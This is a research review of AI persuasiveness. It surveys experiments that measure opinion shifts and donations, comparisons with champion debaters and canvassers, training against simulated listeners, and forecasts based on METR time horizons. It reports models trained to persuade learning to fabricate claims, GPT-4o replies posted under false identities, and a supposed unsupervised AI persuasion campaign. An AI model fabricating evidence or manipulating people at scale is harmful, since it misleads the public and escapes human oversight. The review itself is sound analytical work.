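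Most of the evidence suggests that individual methods give one-off gains. The reward model helped lightly trained models much more than models developers had already refined, and the information prompt gave no overall advantage with the newer models in the US experiments. Ordinary post-training may have already provided part of the benefit, which would explain both results.

Some evidence points to continuing progress. The US experiments tested Grok 4 in both August and November 2025, so it provides a rough baseline for comparing other developers' models. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4 led Grok 4 by 3.2 points in August, and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, led by 6.0 points in November. GPT-4.1 trailed Grok 4 by 1.0 point in August, but GPT-5 led by 3.8 in November. The lead of Google's models grew from 1.4 to 2.9 points. On average, the three developers' models gained 3 points relative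 to Grok 4 in about three months. But the 95% interval runs from roughly −1 to 7 points, and all three gains depend on the same two measurements of Grok 4. The models in November also always argued against the participant's existing view, unlike those in August.

In the 2026 experiments, frontier models with an information prompt and no special training averaged 13.9 pp, about halfway between the 11.8 pp of the best ordinary model and the 15.9 pp of the best combination in the 2025 study. Part of the increase over the ordinary model may come from longer conversations and from issues that champion debaters had chosen as easy to argue.

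These results show that large one-off gains are possible, but they are only weak evidence of a trend. A reasonable six-month forecast would start with the 0.6 pp expected from compute and allow for a sudden gain of 2 to 4 pp if a developer changes its post-training. Assuming that this gain would recur every six months would go well beyond the evidence. To establish a trend, researchers would need to test several successive model versions from the same developer, each with its best prompt, on the same issues.

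### Reinforcement learning with simulated listeners

Reinforcement learning is the most likely source of further gains. It needs very many conversations, and human participants are slow and expensive, so researchers have used other AI models as listeners.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to persuade one with 8 billion, and its success increased significantly. The study's 45 human participants judged whether the listener's changes of opinion were plausible, but the trained model never tried to persuade them. *ToMAP* (2025) also used two models and gave the persuader extra information about what its opponent was thinking. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) used preference optimisation to train a model to choose a psychological strategy to suit the context, and the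 model became notably better at persuading other models. Dalmiere and colleagues tested a similar technique on human readers and found no clear benefit. These last two studies differ in many ways, but their contrasting results are a reason not to assume that a technique that works on models will also work on people.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (October 2026) report larger gains in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*. They gave a simulated listener a hidden personality, such as that of a person who resists any kind of pressure. After each of the persuader's replies, they asked the listener questions outside the conversation, such as whether it felt more open to the proposal, and rewarded the persuader for any increase in the probability of a "yes". The trained model had only 4 billion parameters but won full agreement in 52.5 per cent of 120 test scenarios,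 compared with 25.8 per cent for the best untrained model in a group that included commercial systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. Rejections were about equally rare for every model, so the trained model gained mostly by winning agreement in conversations that would otherwise have ended without a decision.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as prosecutors in historical criminal trials. Another model played a juror who began with a 10 per cent belief that the defendant should be convicted. Before training, the smaller prosecutor raised that belief by 49 percentage points and the larger by 37. After 100 rounds of training, both raised it by 86 points, close to the maximum of 90. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

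The methods that succeeded with the simulated juror may not work on people, because a persuader that practises against one kind of listener can learn that listener's weaknesses. Fabrication was associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but in the 2025 human experiments, instructing a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive. The trained prosecutors also used lines such as "I urge you to update your belief", which sound more like instructions to a language model than an appeal to a jury.

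Researchers disagree about how well models can stand in for people. *ToMAP* reports that models' judgements of persuasion were highly consistent with people's, while Cheng and You cite earlier work in which models' scores correlated poorly with human judgements. Better simulations could bring models' responses closer to people's. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trains a simulated listener to change its beliefs in the way that mathematical models of human reasoning predict.

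None of these studies tested its trained persuader on people, so none provides a percentage-point gain that a forecast of human persuasion should use. But they show that the work could go quickly if the skills transfer to people, because a developer could run thousands of practice conversations without recruiting anyone and would need human participants only to check the result. A reward model like the one from 2025 might transfer better than a simulated listener, because its predictions are based on people's real changes of opinion.

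### How soon small open models could match the frontier

With the reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama reached about 9 pp, roughly matching the 8.6 pp of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The experiments ended in May 2025, so a model small enough to run on a laptop caught up with that frontier model within about nine months of its release. By then the best models were still almost 3 pp ahead, with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o at 11.8 pp.

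In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, lead author Kobi Hackenburg says that fine-tuning can make tiny, publicly downloadable models as persuasive as the largest commercial ones. The small model matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o but not the later version. Its gain came from selecting replies, and fine-tuning the model itself had no reliable effect.

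The complete system was larger and less open than the Llama model alone. The reward model that scored the replies was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained through OpenAI's service, and the small Llama model had to write at least 12 replies for every one it sent. Anyone trying to avoid OpenAI's controls would need to train an open model to do the scoring, which the study did not try, and would need data from tens of thousands of conversations with people.

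A delay of six to twelve months behind the frontier seems a reasonable estimate for a group that already has such data, though it rests mainly on this one case. It is roughly consistent with the four to seven months that AISI found for open-weight models on cyber tasks. A group starting without data would need longer. If reinforcement learning against simulated listeners also makes models more persuasive to people, the data would matter much less, and the delay could shrink to the few weeks needed to train a small model.

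## How AI compares with human persuaders

In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". Hackenburg and colleagues cite his post in the report on their 2026 experiments. Altman did not define superhuman persuasion, so whether his forecast is right depends on the definition used.

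In its weakest sense, superhuman persuasion means persuading better than an average person. A stricter definition requires a system to beat experts, such as professional fundraisers or debating champions. The strongest requires the ability to move almost anyone to almost anything. If ordinary people have an effect of 5 pp and experts 8 pp, a model with an effect of 10 pp meets the first two definitions. To meet the third, it would have to produce much larger shifts reliably, in almost everyone and on nearly every issue. For example, a person who starts at 20 on the 0–100 scale has to move by more than 30 points to support the statement at all.

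*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) uses a finer scale, which runs from the median person to the median professional, the best humans (such as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion) and finally systems clearly better than the best humans. Linch also defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention and inventing ideologies. The experiments mostly measure how far one text conversation changes a stranger's stated opinion, which is much narrower than Linch's definition.

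### Tests against written arguments

Early AI systems did poorly against experts. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2021 debating system that could not match the rhetorical performance of professional debaters. Many of the first tests of language models were easier, comparing short texts written by models with short texts written by people.

In *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*, participants rated how persuasive they found messages in favour of the HPV vaccine. They gave ChatGPT's messages about side effects, stigma and what other people do higher scores than the human ones, but preferred the human messages about how convenient vaccination is. These ratings are weak evidence of persuasion because a reader can admire an argument without changing their mind. Anthropic measured agreement instead in 2024 and found its Claude 3 model roughly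 on par with human writers, according to Linch's summary.

Two tests of GPT-4o show how much results depend on the method. Both used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the forum, and the model scored at about the 78th percentile of human replies. Researchers in Zurich secretly posted GPT-4o's replies on the forum itself, where it reached the 98th percentile. The replies were also written under false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Linch considers the live test more realistic because people who use AI to manipulate others will not follow research ethics either. Both tests used GPT-4o, so the gap between the two percentiles is not evidence of rapid progress.

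### Debates and quizzes with online participants

Later experiments used live conversations. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Each participant argued an assigned side and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

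With this personal information, GPT-4 had 81 per cent higher odds of bringing participants closer to its side than a human opponent without it (95% interval 26 to 161 per cent). If the human's odds were even, GPT-4's would be 1.81 to 1, a probability of 64 per cent. Without the information, GPT-4's odds were 22 per cent higher than the human's, but the interval ran from −16 to 77 per cent, so the experiment did not establish that GPT-4 was more persuasive than people in that case.

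In a simpler analysis, GPT-4's advantage with personal information was 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or 9 points on a 0–100 scale. Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human opponents and had no control group, so this figure is not a persuasive effect as defined for the other experiments. Most of the debates tended to harden participants' views in favour of the side they had to defend. A debater could therefore beat the human opponents just by hardening participants' views less.

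Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) later corrected one of the study's claims in *Author Correction*. They had originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal information than without it. The corrected comparison has an interval from −3 to 128 per cent, which is consistent with no difference. The advantage over human opponents stands, but the study no longer shows that personal information was the reason for it.

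In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave the human persuaders a stronger reason to try. Other researchers often cite this study under the name Schoenegger. It recruited 1,242 people online, most of whom took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Human persuaders were told which answer to promote, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one, and earned money when a quiz taker chose it.

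Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5 per cent of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it and 59.9 per cent when a human did, a difference of 7.6 percentage points (interval 4.7 to 10.6). Claude's lead was 3.5 points when the promoted answer was right and 10.3 when it was wrong. Compared with people who took the quiz alone, quiz takers were 15.1 points less accurate when Claude argued for wrong answers and 7.8 points less accurate when humans did.

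Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank by about 1 point per question, from about 13 points at the start of the quiz to about 4 by the tenth question. Quiz takers who confidently rejected a wrong answer from Claude followed its advice less often afterwards, whereas rejecting a human's wrong answer made no clear difference. This decline would not have shown up in an experiment with a single conversation. If people learn in the same way outside experiments, AI's advantage over humans could be smaller among regular users than among first-time users.

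### The 2026 comparison with experts

By 2025, AI had beaten paid amateurs in at least one setting, but nobody had run a large test against people selected for their skill. Hackenburg and colleagues ran such a test in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and an audience of 6,923 people. The first three experiments measured opinions on ten British policy issues, such as the monarchy, assisted suicide and the pension age, and the fourth measured donations to charity. Participants did not know in advance whether their partner was a human or an AI.

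The researchers recruited four groups of human persuaders in stages. The first experiment used 132 ordinary online workers as the baseline. Another 87 people qualified through a four-round tournament in which 1,154 contestants held 9,475 conversations. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues they expected to argue best and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. The third experiment added 19 professional canvassers, who earned £140 an hour and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best persuaders in each group won prizes of up to £1,000, except among the ordinary workers, who competed for £10 bonuses.

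AI beat every group, as the table shows. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Human group | Effect (pp) | AI's advantage (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 [6.7, 9.7] |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 [4.3, 7.5] |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 [4.1, 7.1] |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 [3.1, 6.1] |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 [2.5, 5.7] |

The size of AI's advantage depends noticeably on which results go into its average. In each of the first four rows, the human effect and AI's advantage add up to about 12.9 pp, AI's average across the three opinion experiments. The last row uses AI's result in the second experiment alone, about 13.8 pp. Across the first two experiments, AI averaged 13.9 pp. When the researchers compared the uncoached debaters with AI in the first experiment only, the gap was 6.0 pp instead of 4.6.

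The professional canvassers did not outperform the tournament winners. The canvassers may have been unused to persuading people by text, since fundraisers of this kind usually work face to face. Their result is therefore a fair measure of how canvassers perform in an online chat, but it may understate how well they persuade in person.

No individual human had an estimated effect above AI's average. The best was a coached debater at 9.9 pp, 4.0 pp below AI. The individual estimates are noisy because each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment. If ratings vary by 15 points around what the first rating predicts, as in the earlier example, the interval around one person's average extends about 7 pp either side. To reduce this noise, Hackenburg and colleagues pulled each estimate towards the average of that person's group. In a second analysis without this adjustment,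 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance if everyone were exactly as persuasive as AI. The experiments make it unlikely that many people with these backgrounds are more persuasive than AI, but they cannot rule out rare exceptions, and they did not include famous politicians or preachers.

AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points. Its advantage was larger among people who began on the opposing side (8.7 points for someone at the 25th percentile of initial agreement) than among those already in favour (3.7 points at the 75th percentile). The advantage should narrow somewhat among people who already agree, because they have less room to move.

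### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

Human experts might catch up by learning from the systems that beat them. To test this, the researchers invited 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and see what the AI would have written at any point.

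After eight hours of coaching, the debaters' messages were 19 per cent longer and made 54 per cent more fact-checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp (interval −0.5 to 2.5). The coaching therefore produced no reliable gain in persuasion, though months of practice might achieve more.

The second experiment also tested the AI with limits on its speed and reply length. Without limits, the models averaged 294 words per reply and began answering almost immediately, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers instructed the models to write about 51 words and delayed each reply by about 92 seconds. Under these limits, AI and the coached debaters tied, with a difference of 0.0 pp (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

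Participants rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower than the unrestricted AI on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned from it. Their enjoyment fell by only half as much, and they found the slowed AI more human. Together with the drop in the number of claims, these ratings suggest that much of AI's lead comes from how much information it can deliver in the time available. At equal speed and length, the models were no better than a coached champion at choosing what to say. Salvi and colleagues similarly limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of their debates. Without personal information, it had no clear lead over ordinary people.

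The original advantage still counts despite the tie, because people who deploy chatbots for persuasion don't have to slow them down. But the advantage may depend heavily on using text. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, a 54-word reply would take 22 seconds and a 294-word reply almost two minutes. Speaking instead of typing would therefore make the human faster and the AI slower.

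The experimental software may also have held back the human persuaders, who could not paste in text or start typing while they waited for an answer. A campaign could give its staff prepared replies to common objections, which would let them deliver more information per minute. All the persuaders were strangers to their audience, so the results are weak evidence of how persuasive a friend, a doctor or a party leader would be to a listener who already trusts them.

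### Raising money for charity

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. They first talked with an AI, one of 18 professional canvassers, or a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve.

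AI raised donations by 21.3 pp of the bonus (about 21 pence per person) compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pp (about 7 pence). These figures come from the study's revised version, dated 9 November 2026. The first version, from June, reported 17.2 and 6.4 pp, so AI's lead grew from 10.8 to 14.7 pp between versions while the canvassers' effect hardly changed.

This is stronger evidence than an opinion rating because participants gave up real money. But the sums were tiny, and participants had just received the money as a bonus. The canvassing firm's earlier donors had given an average of about £36 each, and Linch doubts that a result measured in pence carries over to decisions of that size. Street canvassers also have to persuade people to stop, which the experiment didn't test.

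### Studies that found parity

Other studies have found no overall advantage for AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier comparisons, from seven studies by Linch's count, and estimated the average difference in persuasiveness between models and humans at 0.02 standard deviations. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0–100 scale, that is half a point.

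An average near zero can hide large differences in both directions. Hölbling and colleagues found that the type of model, the design of the conversation and the subject together accounted for 82 per cent of the variation between studies. With so few studies, a statistical model with several factors can fit the differences well by chance, so the percentage is only suggestive. It is consistent with individual experiments, however. In a follow-up to the quiz study, for example, DeepSeek v3 did not significantly outperform human persuaders overall, but it was better than they were at promoting wrong answers.

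In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that an AI model debated about as well as experts. They entered Llama 3.1 405B in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced debaters, and five people rated each debate. Llama won 51.2 per cent of the time and came sixth among the 21 debaters by average score. Raters generally marked it higher than the humans for clarity and confidence, and about the same for evidence and convincingness.

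This result seems to contradict the 2026 experiments, which involved some of the same researchers. One explanation is that the debates used an older model, Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, while the 2026 experiments used newer systems such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Also, a third party judged who had argued better in the debates, while in the opinion experiments the people the persuaders addressed reported their own views. The debate result is also imprecise. If each of the 100 debates counts as one independent result, the interval for the win rate runs from about 41 to 61 per cent, which is consistent with a modest advantage for either side.

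These studies limit the 2026 finding but don't overturn it. Current frontier models outperform skilled people in text conversations where they can write quickly and at length. With an older model, a shorter format or a different task, AI and people can be about equally persuasive.

### How Altman's forecast has fared

If superhuman persuasion means being more persuasive than an average person, AI had reached it in some text settings by 2025. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, the working-paper version of the GPT-4 debate study, found that GPT-4 with personal information beat online debaters. It appeared in March 2024, five months after Altman's post. Claude's lead over paid persuaders in the quiz is better evidence, because both sides had money at stake and Claude needed no personal information.

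If superhuman persuasion means being more persuasive than experts, the 2026 experiments support Altman's claim for opinions and small donations in text, but don't establish it for speech, long relationships or large decisions. Linch uses a broader definition and still places AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional, chiefly because Linch sees few real-world effects as large as professional-level persuasion should produce. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as persuasion. Linch includes the ability to get someone's attention, which Simon treats as a separate obstacle, so a model that wins every conversation but can't start one would be highly persuasive by Simon's definition and only mediocre by Linch's.

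None of these studies shows anything close to an ability to persuade almost anyone of almost anything. An average shift of 13 to 14 percentage points is large for one conversation, but the debaters had chosen issues on which they expected people to be persuadable. When Claude argued for wrong answers in the quiz, people accepted them less than half the time, even though they had little personal stake in most of the questions.

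Altman also predicted that superhuman persuasion would arrive "well before" superhuman general intelligence. The length of that gap depends on when AI reaches superhuman general intelligence, and researchers have no agreed test for that. Even if the forecast is right about experts, its claim about timing could therefore remain unsettled.

### Why milestones do not give a rate

Models first matched human writers, then beat online participants under some conditions, and then beat champion debaters and professional canvassers. This sequence is plausible, but it does not necessarily mean that AI went from amateur to expert level in about two years.

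However, a milestone only sets the latest date by which AI could have passed human persuaders. The first experiment with elite debaters began in October 2025, and AI may have been able to beat them long before. Suppose that AI had an effect of 12.9 pp in early 2026 and debaters had an effect of 8.3 pp. If AI had been gaining 4.6 pp a year, it would have passed the debaters in early 2025; at 2.3 pp a year, it would have passed them in early 2024. The experiment can't show which rate is right, because nobody ran the same test earlier.

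Journal publication adds a further delay. The journal version of the GPT-4 debate study appeared fourteen months after the working paper. A timeline based on journal articles would therefore date that result more than a year too late. It would also make progress look faster than it was if the next result was published sooner after its experiment.

Forecasters could instead subtract an earlier effect from a later one, but the result depends on which earlier figure they pick. AI's average effect in the first two experiments of 2026 was 13.9 percentage points (pp). Subtracting the 2025 average for the information prompt (10.6 pp) suggests a gain of 3.3 pp. If the baseline is the March 2025 version of GPT-4o (11.8 pp), the gain is 2.1 pp. If it is the most persuasive combination of methods in the 2025 study (15.9 pp), AI seems to have become 2.0 pp less persuasive.

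None of these is a measure of progress, because the experiments differed in more than their models. The 2026 conversations were longer than those in the 2025 study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, and they covered only ten issues, which debaters had picked, with a single prompt. The measured effect can be written as

effect = ability of the model + contribution of the test conditions

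so the difference between two studies is the gain in ability plus the change in conditions. If easier issues and longer conversations added 3 pp, then almost all of the apparent gain of 3.3 pp would come from the test. That is a hypothetical figure, but AI's advantage over humans alone varied by 6.6 pp between the easiest and hardest issues of 2026. Comparing the quiz or the GPT-4 debates with these studies is harder still, since they used different scales and reference groups.

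The 2026 experiments don't show a trend among themselves. AI's average across all three opinion experiments was about 1 pp lower than across the first two, so the third must have lowered it. But Hackenburg and colleagues found no meaningful differences between the experiments, and the mix of models changed from one to the next. Neither this fall nor the rise since 2025 is therefore evidence of a trend in AI's persuasiveness.

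### A repeated test that would give a rate

The simplest way to measure progress is to test old and new models in the same experiment. Researchers could randomly assign participants to a developer's leading model from each of the past three years, keeping the issues, time limit, rating scale and neutral control conversation the same. They would also have to try several prompts with each model. Differences between the results would then reflect the models alone.

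Such a test would need about 1,700 people per model to measure the gap between two models to within 1 pp, assuming the same 15-point spread in ratings. If the models came out a year apart and the new one led by 3 pp, the estimated gain would be 2 to 4 pp a year on that task. Testing a third model would show whether the gain was steady or came from a single jump.

This test measures how successive models affect today's audience. To find out whether the audience is changing too, researchers would have to repeat the experiment, for example every six months, and include the same unchanged model each time. An open-weight model would work well because a company cannot withdraw or update the copy researchers have stored.

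Suppose the newest model has an effect of 12 pp in the first round and the unchanged model has an effect of 9 pp. A year later, the newest model's effect is 14 pp and the unchanged model's is 10 pp. The newest model's effect rose by 2 pp, but its lead over the unchanged model grew by only 1 pp, from 3 to 4. The other 1 pp comes from a change in the participants or in public debate, since the unchanged model gained it too.

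Separating the two would require a large sample. The change in the lead depends on four averages, each with its own sampling error, so an interval of ±1 percentage point would take about 3,500 people per model in each round. Two rounds would need about 14,000 conversations, roughly three-quarters of the total in the 2026 experiments.

Each round could also include a human group, to show whether AI's advantage over people is growing. The researchers would have to recruit and pay the group the same way each time, and limit how much its members could learn from earlier rounds. Hackenburg and colleagues have published their data and analysis code, which makes their 2026 design easier to repeat. However, they have released only 24 example conversations, because the full set could be used to train more persuasive models.

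## Whether trends in other AI capabilities apply to persuasion

Until researchers run a repeated persuasion test of that kind, the longest records of AI progress come from other skills, chiefly coding and mathematics. They suggest a simple argument:

1. The general capability of AI models is rising fast.
2. How persuasive a model is depends on its general capability.
3. That dependence will continue.
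4. So persuasion will rise fast as well.

Fast progress in general AI capability is a weak basis for predicting fast progress in persuasion because the two are measured differently. Progress in general capability is usually measured by the length of the computer tasks a model can finish, while progress in persuasion would have to be measured by shifts in human opinion.

### Time horizons and their doubling times

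The best-known measure of general progress is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools over many steps, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and the 50 per cent horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 per cent. The horizon measures how hard a task the agent can manage rather than how long the agent works, which is usually several times less than a person would take.

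In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models using a larger set of 228 tasks. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes (interval 170 to 729) for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. The leading models' horizon doubled every 196 days in data since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

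To project the horizon forward, a forecaster divides the period by the doubling time to get the number of doublings, then multiplies the horizon by 2 raised to that number. With a doubling time of 89 days, a year contains 365 ÷ 89 = 4.1 doublings, so the horizon grows by a factor of 2^4.1, or about 17. The table applies this calculation to each doubling time, starting from a horizon of one work week and counting 52 work weeks to a year.

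| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years | Horizon after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 3.6-fold | 48-fold | 11 months |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 6.9-fold | 330-fold | 6 years |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 20 years |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 17-fold | 5,000-fold | 97 years |

For a three-month forecast, the choice of row matters little, because the horizon grows by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. After a year the fastest projection is about five times the slowest, and after three years about a hundred times. Sampling error widens the range further. The interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days, which alone allows for 110-fold to 1,200-fold growth in three years. Newer data don't make clear which period to use, either. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, with data up to April 2026, shows METR's doubling time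 as about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days overall.

The trend also depends on which tasks are in the test. When METR enlarged its set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although most of the models were the same. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

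### A straight line on another scale

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. A separate Epoch AI analysis estimates that the pace increased in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The newest published scores fit this trend. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 points, 29 more than the leading model had two years earlier.

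The index and the time horizon seem to describe the same progress in different units. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, about five index points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80 per cent success. A year's gain of 14 points is then 2.8 doublings, or about a sevenfold increase in task length. Steady progress on the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon.

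Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale on which a unit always means the same improvement, as a degree always means the same change in temperature. If he is right, METR has shown that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every few months, but not that capability itself doubles, so there is no doubling of capability that could apply to persuasion.

### Progress on tests and progress at work

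METR's main tasks have answers that a program can check, and models do less well on ordinary work. Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. After allowing for unclear or impossible requests, he finds that models could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate. Projections from the index were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because the sources measure human time differently. METR uses the time a skilled newcomer would take, and someone who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster.

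OpenAI's latest figures also show large gains, which the Russian outlet iXBT summarises in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves finished models to users. OpenAI warns that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, which would distort the trend.

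Work that calls for judgement is harder still for models. In a task in METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and that none met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead the index.

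Persuasion doesn't belong clearly with either kind of task, because an experimenter can measure success precisely, but only by asking people. A model that is bad at judging arguments may also still be good at making persuasive ones. Frontier models had beaten champion debaters by the spring of 2026, months before METR found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Why a doubling time does not carry over

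Task length has no upper limit, but an opinion rating can't go above 100. If the control group averages 50, the largest possible persuasive effect is 50 pp. AI's average effect in the 2026 experiments was 12.9 pp. If that doubled every 89 days, it would pass 50 pp within six months, which is impossible. Even at METR's slowest doubling time, 196 days, it would pass 50 pp in 13 months.

The ceiling is still far enough away to leave room for a gain of several points. But a bounded measure usually rises more slowly as it nears its limit, even if an underlying quantity keeps doubling. Suppose a listener chooses between two answers, and the odds of choosing the one a model promotes start even and double every year. The probability goes from 50 per cent to 67, 80 and then 89, so the yearly gain shrinks from 17 points to 13 and then 9.

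A persuasive conversation is a short task, lasting about 14 minutes in the 2026 experiments. A model whose time horizon grows from a day to a month can complete longer tasks, but a 14-minute conversation doesn't require that ability.

Persuasion might instead gain a fixed number of percentage points for each step in general capability. The 2025 study compared models by training compute and not by Epoch AI's index, but a rough conversion is possible:

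1. Growth in compute adds about 1.1 pp a year, while the index rises by 14 points.
2. Each index point then goes with 1.1 ÷ 14 = 0.08 pp.
3. Each doubling of the time horizon, or five index points, goes with 0.4 pp.

On these numbers, a model that can finish tasks seven times as long is about 1 percentage point more persuasive. The conversion leaves out gains from post-training and prompts, so the true figure could well be higher. But it shows that task length can grow exponentially while persuasiveness grows slowly and steadily.

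Even training compute is only loosely linked to persuasiveness among the models people use. Grok-3 and Grok 4 were both less persuasive than models trained with less compute. Rankings on skills with checkable answers can also differ from the overall index. GPT-6 Astra leads that index, but Lee gives it 164 for software engineering, behind 167 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Since the index doesn't rank these two models correctly on software engineering, it is unlikely to rank them reliably on persuasion.

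The best reason to expect persuasion to keep improving is that AI has progressed in so many areas. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, although the time horizons differed greatly. The recent acceleration probably came from reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, which Epoch AI notes roughly coincided with it. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer, so persuasion may have accelerated less than coding. General progress makes further gains in persuasion likely, but forecasters can infer very little from it about the size of those gains.

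### Agents that work for days

Longer time horizons could increase AI's influence even if individual conversations become no more persuasive. An agent that can work for days might find people who are open to a message, stay in contact with them for weeks and test which arguments work best.

Holding a thousand separate conversations is a 14-minute task done a thousand times, which chatbots can already do. METR's guide similarly describes solving a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems are independent. But running the campaign around the conversations requires a long time horizon, because each step depends on the results of earlier ones.

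Better planning could greatly increase an agent's total influence by letting it reach more people, whereas its persuasive effect cannot exceed 50 percentage points. Suppose an agent reaches 1,000 people a month with an effect of 10 points. If better planning lets it reach 5,000, its total influence rises fivefold. To match that with the original 1,000 people, it would need the maximum effect of 50 points.

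Whether an AI agent could run a persuasion campaign for weeks with little supervision is still conjecture, but researchers have demonstrated parts of such a system separately. Models persuade people in single conversations, agents complete software tasks that take a person days, and one person can supervise several agents at once. According to iXBT, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at a time by mid-October, and over a tenth were running at least 16. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it notes that most jobs involve other people and goals that no algorithm can score. A political campaign involves both, so an agent's ability to complete software tasks that take a person a work week does not imply that it could do a week's worth of competent campaigning.

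The reliability a campaign needs is hard to estimate. One wrong step can ruin a computer program, but a campaign loses almost nothing when a message goes unanswered. However, a journalist who traces a single fake account could expose the whole operation. An agent that succeeds half the time might therefore be good enough to run outreach but too risky to manage the entire campaign.

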